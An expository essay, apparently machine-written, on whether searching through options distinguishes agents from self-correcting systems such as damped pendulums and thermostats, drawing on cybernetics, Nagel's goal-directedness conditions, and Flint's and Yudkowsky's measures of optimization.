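# Search spaces and the difference between agents and self-correcting physical systems

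## Pendulums, thermostats and agents: the basic terms

An agent, in the everyday sense, is something that acts to bring about an end. Many things that few people would call agents also reach an end state reliably, and philosophers, engineers and computer scientists disagree about what distinguishes them from agents. A pendulum with some friction in its bearing comes to rest hanging straight down after being released from almost any angle. A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature in mild or cold weather. A chess program plays towards checkmate against opponents whose moves its programmers could not foresee. Most people would readily call only the chess program an agent, although all three systems reach much the same end state from many starting points and recover from some interference on the way.

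One possible explanation for the difference is that the chess program searches through many possible moves before it makes one, and the pendulum does not. Whether search distinguishes agents from self-correcting physical systems depends on what "search space" means, and people use the term in several ways.

### The pendulum

Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives an equation of motion for a simple pendulum. With no motor on the pivot, it comes down to

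ml²θ'' + bθ' + mgl sin θ = 0

Here θ is the angle of the rod from hanging straight down, θ' is the speed at which that angle changes, and θ'' is the rate at which that speed changes. The mass of the bob is m, the length of the rod is l, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Each term is a torque, or turning force. The term ml²θ'' represents inertia, which makes a heavy bob on a long rod hard to speed up or slow down. The term bθ' represents friction, which grows with speed and always opposes the motion, and b is its strength. The term mgl sin θ represents gravity, which pulls the bob back towards the bottom. The torque from gravity is greatest when the rod is horizontal and zero when the rod hangs straight down or balances straight up.

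The effect of friction shows most clearly in the pendulum's energy, E = ½ml²θ'² − mgl cos θ, where the first part is energy of motion and the second is energy of height. Its rate of change is θ'(ml²θ'' + mgl sin θ). By the equation of motion the bracket equals −bθ', so

dE/dt = −bθ'²

Because a square is never negative, the energy never rises, and it falls whenever the pendulum moves. At the end of each swing the loss stops for an instant, but gravity sets the bob moving again and the loss resumes. The pendulum can stay still only where gravity exerts no torque, either at the bottom or balanced at the top. The slightest nudge tips it off the top, so it comes to rest at the bottom, where its energy is lowest. For small swings, the width of the swing halves at regular intervals, about every 14 seconds with a 1-kilogram bob, a 1-metre rod and b = 0.1 in matching units.

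If b is zero, the pendulum's energy never changes. A frictionless pendulum released from 20 degrees swings out to 20 degrees on either side for ever. If someone's push widens the swing to 30 degrees, it swings to 30 degrees for ever. Gravity still pulls it towards the bottom, but it arrives there at full speed and keeps going. In Tedrake's terms, the bottom is still stable, because a small push leads only to a small swing, but it is not asymptotically stable, because nearby motions do not converge on it. A pull towards an end state is therefore not enough for self-correction. Something must also remove the error, as friction does in the damped pendulum by turning the extra energy into heat.

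Friction slows a pendulum without measuring anything. A motor on a frictionless pivot could instead read the pendulum's speed from a sensor and apply a torque of −bθ'. Both pendulums would follow the same equation, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them swing.

### The thermostat

A thermostat does contain a sensor. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, opens with the usual teaching example, a household gas furnace. The sensor reads the air temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the set point, the temperature the occupant has chosen. If the room is too cold, a switch opens the gas valve and lights the furnace. The furnace heats the room faster than heat leaks out through the walls, the sensor reads the warmer air, and the loop repeats. Once the room is warm enough, the switch shuts the valve, and the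 room cools until the furnace relights. In the chapter's worked case, the outside air stays at 50 °F (10 °C), and at six in the morning the set point rises from 55 to 65 °F (13 to 18 °C). The furnace heats the room to the new set point, and the temperature then cycles around it.

A feedback system, or controller, senses its distance from a target and acts to reduce that distance. A heater on a timer warms a room, but it is not a feedback system, because opening a window doesn't change when it runs.

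If a furnace came on and went off at exactly the same temperature, it would keep switching between the two states, so designers leave a gap. Ramaraj and Sparn (2025), in *Evaluating Thermostats’ Deadbands Using HVAC Hardware-In-the-Loop Experiment for Advanced Control Strategies*, define the deadband as the difference between the set point and the temperature at which the equipment switches on or off. With a set point of 20 °C and a deadband of half a degree on each side, a heater starts at 19.5 °C and stops at 20.5 °C. Ramaraj and Sparn ran five commercial thermostats through the same simulated Californian summer day, each controlling a real heat pump in cooling mode. A thermostat with very small deadbands ran the pump for 200 minutes, and one with wide deadbands ran it for 168. The small deadbands kept the temperature steadier but made the pump switch frequently, which can shorten the life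 of the equipment. According to Google, a Nest thermostat turns the system on when the room is about 0.6 °C away from the set temperature and runs it until the room is slightly past that temperature.

Because of the gap, the room temperature alone does not determine what happens next. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, describes a thermostat with six states, which combine two conditions of the device (off and heating) with three of the room (cold, comfortable and hot). The device heats when the room is cold and turns off when the room is hot. In a comfortable room it stays as it was, so even this device has one bit of memory.

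### The chess program

Like a thermostat, a chess program runs in a loop: it reads the position, moves, waits for the reply and reads the position again. The difference is that before moving, a typical program lists its legal moves, works out the position each would produce, lists the opponent's replies, and continues to some depth. It scores the positions at the ends of these lines and plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent replies as well as possible. White has 20 legal first moves, 16 with pawns and 4 with knights, and Black has 20 replies to each, so looking one move ahead for each side means considering 400 sequences.

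A thermostat also has actions, which Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) list in their lecture slides as heat on and heat off. But a simple thermostat goes from its reading to one of these actions by a fixed rule, without predicting the result of either.

### States, targets and perturbations

The *configuration space* of a system is the set of all states it could be in, under a stated description. A state of the pendulum is an angle and a speed. The angle alone is not enough, because a bob hanging still at the bottom and a bob swinging through the bottom will move differently afterwards. For the thermostat and its room, a state is the air temperature and the switch position. For chess, it is the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is and a few details such as the right to castle. Every such description leaves something out, such as the temperature of the pendulum's bearing or the thermostat's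 wiring.

The *target set* is the set of states the system tends towards. For the damped pendulum, it contains one state, with angle and speed both zero. For the thermostat, it is a cycle through a narrow band of temperatures, and for the chess program, it is the huge set of positions in which the program has given checkmate.

The starting states from which a system reaches its target set form its *basin of attraction*. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows to the lowest point. Tedrake shows that a very heavily damped pendulum reaches the bottom from every angle except straight up. With lighter damping, a fast start may carry the bob over the top several times, but it still settles at the bottom unless it starts exactly balanced at the top or follows one of the rare motions that would come to rest there. A thermostat's basin ends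 where the furnace can no longer produce more heat than the house loses. The thermostat also corrects only the temperature at its own sensor, so if the sensor is in the living room, a fire there can leave the study cold. The positions from which a chess program wins depend on its opponent.

A *perturbation* is an outside change to a system's state while it is running, such as a push on the bob, a door left open in winter, or a hand shifting a bishop. If the change leaves the system's workings intact, it has the same effect as starting the system from a new state, and the system recovers if that state lies inside the basin. If the change damages the workings, the system may not recover. *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint's essay explaining optimisation in these terms, gives the example of a ball in a valley. The ball rolls back to the bottom after a change to its position or speed, but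 not if someone turns it into a cube.

Flint calls a system an "optimizing system" if it moves from a broad basin of states to a smaller target set and still does so after perturbations. The damped pendulum and the thermostat qualify. A satellite does not, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. The frictionless pendulum fails for the same reason. A bottle cap, an example Flint takes from Daniel Filan, does not qualify either. The cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, but the states it preserves are the only states it can start from, and a molecule that gets out does not return.

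A *search space* is the set of candidate actions, plans or solutions that a search chooses from. At the start of a game, the chess program's configuration space contains every position that could ever arise, while its search space contains its 20 possible moves and the lines of play that follow from them. The pendulum has a configuration space but no search space. An engineer could write down a search space with two members for the thermostat, but the thermostat does not search it.

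### Three meanings of size

Somebody who says that agents have larger search spaces than pendulums could have any of three quantities in mind.

One measure is the number of starting states that a system can correct, which is the size of its basin. The pendulum has a very large basin. Angles and speeds vary continuously, so counting states requires choosing how finely to divide them, and basin size can then be measured in bits. Robustness is a related measure of how many ways, and how far, a perturbation can move a system without keeping it from its target.

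The number of candidate actions or plans that a system compares before it acts is separate from the width of its basin. The pendulum and the thermostat compare none, however wide their basins are.

People may also mean the number of different goals that a system could have. Flint calls this retargetability, meaning how easily a small change can give the system a new target while keeping it equally effective. A thermostat with a dial from 10 to 30 °C in half-degree steps has 41 possible targets. A pendulum stays at rest at 30 degrees from the vertical only while someone applies a steady torque of half mgl. Reversing the sign of the scores in a chess program is a tiny edit that makes it play to lose just as thoroughly.

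| System | Starting states it corrects | Candidates it compares | Goals a small change could give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frictionless pendulum | None | None | None |
| Damped pendulum | Nearly every angle and speed | None | Only the one it has |
| Thermostat | Any temperature within the heater's power | None | Every setting on the dial |
| Chess program | Positions it can still win | Very many lines of play | Any result its scoring rule can express |

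A system can also search a great deal without correcting itself. A program might receive one chess problem, examine a million lines, print a forced mate and stop. It has searched far more than any thermostat, but if somebody then moves a pawn, the printed answer may be wrong and the program will not correct it.

Accounts of agency differ partly over which of these systems they count as agents. Flint grades systems by robustness, and suggests that the ability to take on new targets may be close to what people mean by agency. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) instead classifies systems by where their behaviour comes from, on a continuum from fixed procedures through adjustable rules and planners to systems that make up courses of action as they run. He reserves the word "agent" for systems at that last end. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic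 Systems* (2026) similarly treats even a fully autonomous system as lacking agency if its control law is fixed.

### The word "agent"

Many AI textbooks use the word "agent" far more loosely. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Poole and Mackworth define an agent as something that acts in an environment, and their examples range from worms and thermostats to companies and countries. They even include wind and rain eroding a landscape, as agents that arguably do not compute. That definition seems to include a pendulum too. Their *Agents Situated in Environments* distinguishes purposive agents, which have goals or preferences, from the rest, which it groups together as "nature", but it treats the choice between the two as a modelling assumption. According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), Russell and Norvig's textbook sorts agents into five kinds of increasing sophistication.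 The simplest are reflex agents, which respond to what they currently perceive by fixed rules, and the thermostat is a standard example. Wooldridge and colleagues list it under "Simple (Uninteresting) Agents".

Other papers reach different conclusions about whether a thermostat is an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says it isn't, because it only compares the current temperature with the set point and lacks what the paper calls "significance appraisal". *Discovering Agents* (2022) asks whether a system would adapt if the consequences of its actions changed. A finished thermostat fails this test, but the thermostat together with the process that designed it passes, because designers who knew of the change would have built it differently. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Orseau, McGill and Legg, treats the thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "start heating below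 this temperature" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" describe it about equally simply.

The loose usage does little harm in a textbook, where the authors want one vocabulary that covers everything from a thermostat to a society, but it is much less useful for explaining what the chess program has that the pendulum lacks. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes this objection using the examples of a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell, all of which can show stable or recurrent behaviour. If an observer only has to identify a preferred state to call something an agent, all four qualify, and the word no longer distinguishes between them.

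## Whether feedback already makes a system goal-directed

One way to separate agents from pendulums is to say that every feedback system has a goal. On this view, a thermostat is goal-directed and a pendulum is not. Since a thermostat compares no options, a system could then be goal-directed without a search space.

### Purpose as negative feedback

The view goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. Teleology, the study of ends and goals, had a poor reputation among scientists because it seemed to let a future result cause a present event. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to keep the idea of purpose without that kind of cause. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device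 for forecasting where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed studying an object only through its inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as with a thrown stone. They divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. It is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else.

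"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the common view that every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave randomly. A clock is useful, but its hands move towards no final condition. People can aim a gun at a target or fire it at nothing in particular, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun works. A target-seeking torpedo, however, has a built-in purpose, because signals from the target steer it.

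Like a thermostat, the torpedo works by negative feedback, which reduces error. Rosenblueth and colleagues ended by treating "teleological behaviour" and "behaviour controlled by negative feedback" as synonyms. They considered a snake's strike at a frog purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct on the way, although the snake needed some signal from the frog before it began. A chess program that prints a forced mate and stops resembles the snake, while one that reads the board after each reply is more like the torpedo.

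Feedback can also go wrong. If a machine chasing a moving light swings too far one way, the light drives it back even harder, and it may overshoot by more each time until it misses altogether. The essay compares the machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. The patient sits still without trouble, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Like the pendulum, a controller needs damping to settle.

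This definition of purpose doesn't require search, or even foresight. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to and shows no sign of predicting where a moving source will go, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be. The essay counts both as teleological and distinguishes them only by whether they predict. A bacterium that swims towards food would presumably belong with the amoeba.

### Why a pendulum does not count

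The essay does not discuss pendulums, but its division between active and passive behaviour implies that they are not purposeful. Only active behaviour can be purposeful, and a pendulum's behaviour is passive because the energy in its swing comes from whoever lifted or pushed the bob. Without that division, pendulums would be hard to exclude, because the torque from gravity depends on how far the bob is from the bottom, which fits the phrase "controlled by the margin of error" fairly well.

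However, energy is a doubtful reason for excluding it. The essay's own example of passive behaviour includes a soaring bird, which uses the energy of the air but still steers. *The Things We Do* takes the flush toilet as its first example of a feedback device, because it keeps the water in its tank at a set level. As the tank fills, a float rises and shuts the valve. The pressure in the pipe drives the water, and the float only controls it, so the toilet seems to count as passive too.

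A better reason is that the pendulum contains no separate signal. In a thermostat, the warmth that reaches the sensor only operates a switch, while the furnace heats the house. An installer could wire that switch backwards, so that the furnace came on when the room was hot. A pendulum has no such connection to reverse, because gravity acting on the displaced bob produces the restoring torque directly.

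### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the scheme was too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. A parked car would behave whenever a bus went past. He also noted that the essay never defined "correlation", and he took the word to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. If a goal requires only this, a motionless pendulum bob has reached one, because it stands in a definite spatial relationship to its pivot.

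Taylor also raised a harder problem, doubting that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Suppose a torpedo follows the noise of a ship's propellers, hits the hull and explodes, and its wreckage sinks to the seabed. The navy would say that the goal was to hit the ship, but the torpedo also reached the seabed. A defender of the feedback view can answer that the torpedo corrects its course when the ship turns, but not when the depth of the seabed changes. But if the ship drops a noisy decoy, the torpedo will follow the decoy. Judging by its behaviour alone, its goal was the noise all along, and following the decoy is a mistake only because the navy intended the torpedo to hit the ship.

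Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. As *The Things We Do* recounts, they imagined a car chasing a man, driven either by a person or by mechanical controls. If both cars swerve whenever the man swerves, an analysis of behaviour gives no ground for calling only one chase purposeful. This is a good reply to the claim that machines cannot behave purposefully simply because they are machines, but it does less to settle how to identify the goal. A car driven by a person might move the same way whether the driver meant to run the man down or only to frighten him, though we could ask the driver which he meant.

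### Nagel's three conditions

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia, tried to make the feedback view precise enough to exclude pendulums. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) traces the attempt from a 1961 book to the lectures, in which Nagel defended what he called the system-property view. On this view, goal-directedness is a property of how a system is organised, and its definition doesn't refer to consciousness or anyone's intentions.

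Two of Nagel's conditions for goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence, concern behaviour. Bedau illustrates them in *Goal-directed systems and the good* with the system that keeps water at about 90 per cent of a mammal's blood. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water, and its muscles adjust how fast they release it. The system is *plastic* because it can reach the same state from different starting points and by different routes. It is *persistent* because, within limits, it adjusts to whatever threatens to push it off course. Nagel used the knee-jerk reflex as a contrast. The nervous system controls the kick as if by a program, but the reflex lacks persistence because nothing adjusts to produce the kick if someone holds the leg down.

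A damped pendulum has both plasticity and persistence, since it reaches the bottom from either side and returns there after a gust of wind. A marble in a bowl does the same. Bedau also counts the steady swing of a frictionless pendulum as an equilibrium of this kind, but that seems wrong, since a push permanently changes the width of the swing. Nagel himself conceded that persistence and plasticity fit almost any process that restores an equilibrium, and that a concept applying to nearly everything would be useless.

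He therefore added a third condition, that the variables governing the system must be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

The pendulum fails the test if the two variables are the displacement of the bob and the torque that pulls it back. With a 1-kilogram bob on a 1-metre rod, gravity exerts a torque of about 4.9 newton-metres at 30 degrees from the vertical and about 1.7 at 10 degrees. The law of gravity and the shape of the device allow only one torque at each angle, so a bob at 30 degrees cannot have the torque it would have at 10 degrees. A thermostat seems to pass, because no law of nature determines whether the furnace is on or off when a room is at 18 °C. In a house without a thermostat, it could be either.

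### Whether the independence test survives

Nagel's wording does not make clear which variables have to be independent, and Bedau works through the possibilities. If any two will do, it is easy to build a pendulum that qualifies. The bob could hang from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, or from a balloon that drifts up and down, so that gravity on the bob varies slightly with the air pressure. Most real pendulums have some such complication, and it does not make them goal-directed. Requiring two independent *restoring* forces excludes the rubber band and the balloon, but it admits a steel bob with a magnet underneath. Requiring the two restoring forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the blood system, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood, not to each other.

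The remaining version is the one used above, which requires the deflection to be independent of the force that corrects it. This version excludes all of these pendulums, but it also excludes a working thermostat. With the dial at 20 °C, the furnace is always on at 18 °C and always off at 22 °C, and it can be in either state only within the deadband. Any other working controller is excluded for the same reason, because a controller's job is to make the correction depend on the error.

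Nagel repaired the test by disregarding any dependence that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor on a steam engine, which has two weighted arms that spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, partly closing the steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The connected engine passes the repaired test because its construction, and not a law of nature alone, links the speed to the spread. Similarly, the thermostat passes because someone could disconnect it.

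Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble. If someone smashes the bowl or slices off its sides, nothing pushes the marble back when it rolls away. The link between displacement and restoring force depends on how the system is built, so the marble also passes the revised test.

One possible answer is to require that the correcting part still work after someone disconnects it from whatever it measures. A furnace and a steam valve meet this requirement, but the side of a bowl does not. Disconnecting the governor leaves the engine and the arms intact, and each can then vary freely, whereas smashing the bowl destroys the part that did the restoring.

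Even this stricter test gives an odd result for the two pendulums that move identically, one slowed by friction and the other by a motor connected to a speed sensor. If someone unplugs the sensor, the motor can apply any torque at any speed, so the motorised pendulum passes. The friction in a bearing has no sensor to unplug, so the ordinary pendulum fails. The test therefore depends on internal structure, which Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately left out. It identifies a real difference in construction, a control connection that someone could remove or rewire, but it is much less clear that adding a speed sensor and a motor is enough to give a pendulum a goal.

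The test also depends on how much physics is known. According to Suppes, Nagel was content to call variables independent if no *known* law connects them. Nagel had already observed in his 1961 book that scientists sometimes reclassify a system as they learn more physics. Before Newton, people thought that falling stones and rising smoke were heading for their natural places. By the standard of known laws, someone ignorant of mechanics could reasonably call the pendulum goal-directed too.

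Any attempt to define goals by what a system would do in other circumstances seems to face this sort of problem. Tugby argues in *The property of goal-directedness* that it is hard to rid such definitions of counterexamples without making them circular or trivial. Bedau's series of modified pendulums illustrates this well.

### Feedback accounts today

The feedback view has nevertheless lasted. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares humans with other animals, treats feedback control as the basis of agency in a 2022 book and a 2025 paper. This is a weaker claim than saying that feedback is all there is to agency, and it allows for large differences between a thermostat and a person. But it places the decisive step at the point where a system begins to compare its situation with a goal, which is a simpler ability than search.

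Philosophers disagree about whether feedback is enough to make a system goal-directed. In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) writes that thermostats and snake plants are arguably goal-directed, and that the water cycle might be too. He does not treat every goal-directed system as a purposeful agent. If he is right, feedback could make a system goal-directed without making it an agent.

The 1943 idea has also returned in work on AI. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply it to agents built on language models, starting from the standard feedback rule

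u = K(r − y)

Here r is the target, y is the measured output, K is the strength of the response and u is the correction. An electric heater with a K of 500 watts per degree would supply 1,000 watts if the room were 2 degrees too cold. Wang and colleagues note that a system without this feedback loop cannot correct itself unless the thing it controls is already stable. A damped pendulum is already stable, so its return to the bottom is not evidence of a controller.

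For a language-model agent, feedback arrives as text, such as an error message from a program it ran. Wang and colleagues describe a failure they call feedback blindness, in which the model repeats its earlier plan without taking the result into account. Such a system can write a long, sensible plan but responds to what happened less well than a thermostat, which cannot plan. A system can therefore have one of these abilities without the other.

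### Self-maintenance and norms

A broken thermostat raises another difficulty for the feedback view. If the sensor reads three degrees too high and the dial is set to 20 °C, the thermostat will persistently hold the room at about 17 °C, from many starting temperatures. By Nagel's behavioural conditions, its goal is 17 °C and it is pursuing that goal successfully, but the people in the house would call it faulty. Bedau argues that malfunctioning systems generally count as directed to the wrong goal on such accounts, and he blames the attempt to define goals without reference to value.

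Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, likewise insist that an explanation in terms of goals must allow for error, which is possible for an animal but not for a moving planet. We must then explain where the standard of correctness comes from. The thermostat's standard comes from the people who made it and set the dial.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argued in 2009 that an agent must maintain itself and generate its own norms. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) takes from their review the idea that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and he notes that their work draws heavily on the biologists Maturana and Varela. He first asks what makes something a single entity. He proposes that each part of an entity makes every other part more probable. For example, half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. He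 acknowledges that soap bubbles also have this property, so being a single entity cannot be enough for agency.

A bacterium counts as goal-directed on this account. It takes in food, uses it to rebuild its own parts, and swims in ways that help it find more. If it swims towards a chemical that poisons it, it has gone wrong by the standard of its own survival, whether or not anyone is watching. The thermostat has no comparable stake in the temperature, because it does not build or repair itself and a cold room is bad only for the occupants.

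A chess program fails to qualify as an agent for much the same reason. Losing a game does not damage it, and winning does not help keep it running. Its programmers supplied the rule that makes checkmate valuable. On this account, search is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agency, since an organism that compares no plans can be an agent while a program that examines millions of lines of play is not one.

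However, the account does not explain why the chess program is so much better than the thermostat at reaching its goal against resistance. It puts both in the same category because their goals come from someone else, so explaining the difference requires another distinction. One can also accept that the bacterium has a stake in its own success but deny that having a stake is what makes something an agent. A human employee is still an agent when she pursues a goal that someone else chose and that brings her no benefit.

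### Revising one's own conduct

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes a different addition. It treats behaviour as agentic if it is "directed, situated, constrained and revisable", and says that a thermostat merely reacts. The paper credits Rosenblueth and colleagues with showing how a machine could be purposive, but argues that their account starts only once a target is active. Feedback explains how a system keeps to that target, but not how one target comes to matter more than another or when the right response is to wait.

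In the paper's account, feedback counts as revision only if it updates what the system represents, what it is committed to and how it will behave in future. A thermostat makes corrections without this kind of revision, because it responds to a cooling room by applying the same rule as before. If a window has been open for three hours and the furnace has run all that time without warming the room, an ordinary thermostat will keep heating. A device that detected the lack of progress and switched to sending the owner a message would have revised how it behaves, at least in a modest way.

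Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between first-order and second-order regulation. A first-order agent responds to the state of its environment, while a second-order agent also monitors its own reasoning, so it can notice that it has repeated the same action many times in a row. They argue that feedback from the environment cannot correct this kind of failure, because the fault lies in the regulating process itself.

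Bacteria are difficult to place by this criterion. A bacterium can adjust its sensitivity as the background concentration of a chemical changes, which an ordinary thermostat does not do. But it does little within its lifetime to revise what it swims towards. Much of that revision happens over generations, through natural selection. A strict reading of the criterion would therefore exclude the individual bacterium, which the self-maintenance account treats as a clear case of an agent.

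Whether a chess program counts as an agent depends on the kind of program. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* gives a game-playing agent that learns by playing against itself as an example of autonomous agency. Such a system changes how it plays based on its results. A traditional program with a fixed scoring rule changes its plan after every reply, but it never changes how it evaluates positions, even over many games. The paper is theoretical and mainly concerns personal assistants, so it offers no experiment showing how much revision is enough for agency.

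Revision still involves feedback. Wang and colleagues describe a second-order regulator as a rule that takes a record of past performance and returns one of the available control laws, which makes it a feedback loop whose output is another feedback loop. Such a regulator might search by trying out several control laws and keeping the best. It might also go straight from the record to a new law, as a thermostat goes from a temperature reading to a switch setting, and revision would then need no more search than a thermostat does.

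## How many starting states a system can correct

The accounts above are attempts to find something that agents have and pendulums lack, such as a sensor or the ability to revise a rule. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint proposed that the difference is a matter of degree. He ranked a ball rolling into a valley and a robot pursuing a goal on the same scale, by how much interference each can overcome.

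### Flint's definition and his three measures

Flint's opening example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with the guess x = 1 and measures the error as (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the answer. At each step it calculates the slope of the error at the current guess and moves the guess slightly downhill, stopping when the slope is nearly zero. If a programmer pauses the program and changes the guess from 1.3 to 5, the program continues from 5 and still finishes at 1.414. Most software cannot recover from this kind of change. For example, overwriting a variable in a busy web server will often crash it.

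Flint's definition of an optimizing system generalises from this case. It covers any system that moves from a broad basin to a smaller target set despite perturbations. A reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that the clause about perturbations adds nothing, because a system will reach the target anyway after a perturbation that leaves it in its basin. Without that clause, the definition describes a standard mathematical attractor, a connection Flint himself draws.

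It can be hard to work out how far a basin extends, even for a few lines of code. Flint overestimates the basin of the square-root program when he takes it to be every number the computer can store. With his step size of 0.001, guesses between about 0 and 15 reach 1.414, but a negative guess such as −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and after a guess of 30 every step overshoots by more than the one before.

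The definition applies to whole physical systems. Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing a team of builders, their food, a stock of materials and a blueprint. Left alone, the contents tend towards an arrangement that includes a finished house. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. Flint counts the builders and the materials together as one optimizing system, so there is no need to identify in advance which part is the optimizer.

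He grades such systems by three measures: robustness, duality and retargetability. A system can be robust in some respects and not in others. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another street, but probably not if someone scrambles the memory that holds its software. Duality is the extent to which the part doing the optimizing can be told apart from the part being optimized. It is high for a robot carrying a vase, since the robot is clearly doing the optimizing and the vase is being optimized. Retargetability is also high for this robot, because changing a few memory cells could make it take the vase to a different table.

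### From a ball in a valley to a robot

A ball in a valley is about the simplest system that meets the definition. It rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a fence across the slope stops it.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target is the same, but a capable robot can lift the ball over the fence, so the system overcomes obstacles that gravity alone could not. Flint imagines a series of systems between the ball alone and the ball with the robot, each a little more robust than the last, and sees no sharp line where optimization begins.

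The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect. Very few microscopic changes would keep a lone ball from reaching the bottom of a valley, but changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot. Changing a different bit might reverse its goal, so that it carries the ball to the highest point it can find. The combined system is more robust to changes in the ball and valley but less robust to changes in the robot, and Flint gives no rule for adding the two together.

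A tree fits the definition without a separate engine. Flint imagines one in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. Nearly every arrangement of the cube's atoms would be a thin gas, and only a tiny fraction would contain a full-grown tree, yet a seed in the soil grows into one. The tree keeps growing if it loses its leaves or a branch, and it may even sprout a new trunk if it is cut down. Its final shape will differ, but the target set includes all full-grown shapes.

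Natural selection acts over generations, so it isn't the engine in a single tree. DNA is a better candidate, but every cell has its own copy, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell's machinery. The tree is also hard to retarget, because giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the genes in all its cells at once.

Flint's two examples of systems that don't correct themselves are the satellite and a billiard table with the balls in motion. If someone moves one ball while the others are rolling, they will probably all come to rest somewhere different. Later, Flint lists a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into. This seems to be a mistake, since he has already said that the satellite does not return to its orbit after a disturbance. A thermostat's cycle around its set point is a better example.

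The billiard table fails only if the target is a particular arrangement of the balls. If the target is "every ball at rest", the table passes, because friction stops the balls wherever they start, even if someone disturbs them. A satellite in low orbit also passes if the target is a burnt wreck on the ground, because the thin upper air slowly drags it down. The definition therefore needs a rule about which target sets are legitimate.

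### Yudkowsky's measure

Flint presents his account as an alternative to an earlier one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky measures optimization by how unlikely the result would have been without it. He needs two things, an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting them. The score is

bits = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

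Each additional bit means the target was half as large. An outcome that only one random try in a million would match or beat scores 19.9 bits. Suppose a room could be at any of 400 temperatures, in steps of a tenth of a degree from 0 °C, and the occupant wants it as close to 20 °C as possible. If it ends up at 20.2 °C, five of the 400 steps are at least as good, so the score is log₂(80), or 6.3 bits. If it ends up at 22 °C, 41 steps are at least as good, and the score falls to 3.3 bits. Flint's definition doesn't grade outcomes this way, because a state is either in the target set or outside it.

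Flint and Yudkowsky also disagree about what makes a system impressive. Flint looks mainly at whether it would still have succeeded after a disturbance, while Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the result was. *Draft introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary planet where space probes that land in a crater roll to the bottom almost regardless of how they are built, and a rocket carries rock samples back to Earth. The crater is very hard to interfere with, but its result is modest. The rocket achieves something far less likely to happen by chance, and it can only get off the ground if its parts are arranged in a very specific way.

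Yudkowsky adds the condition that talk of goals is useful when people can predict an outcome but not the steps that lead to it. For example, people can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner, even though her next move is hard to guess. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it "wants" heads doesn't help anyone predict more. The condition would probably exclude the pendulum too, because a student with the equation of motion can predict every swing. However, it depends partly on what the observer knows, so it is no longer a measure of the system alone.

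One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a more basic objection to using the number of bits alone, which was that it seemed to depend mainly on the size of the problem and ignored how many attempts the optimizer had made. Yudkowsky had already told another reader that he was trying to measure only the size of the target, not the difficulty of finding it.

### Comparing four systems in bits

Flint can compare the ball with and without its robot fairly easily because both systems have the same target, and the ball with the robot reaches it on every slope where the ball alone would, as well as when fences are in the way. The system with the robot is therefore more robust to changes in the valley, and seeing this requires no counting. A pendulum and a thermostat can't be compared this way, so ranking them requires a unit that applies to both.

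The obvious unit is the bit. Dividing the number of states in the basin by the number in the target set, and taking the logarithm to base 2, shows how many times the system halves the range of possibilities:

log₂(basin states ÷ target states)

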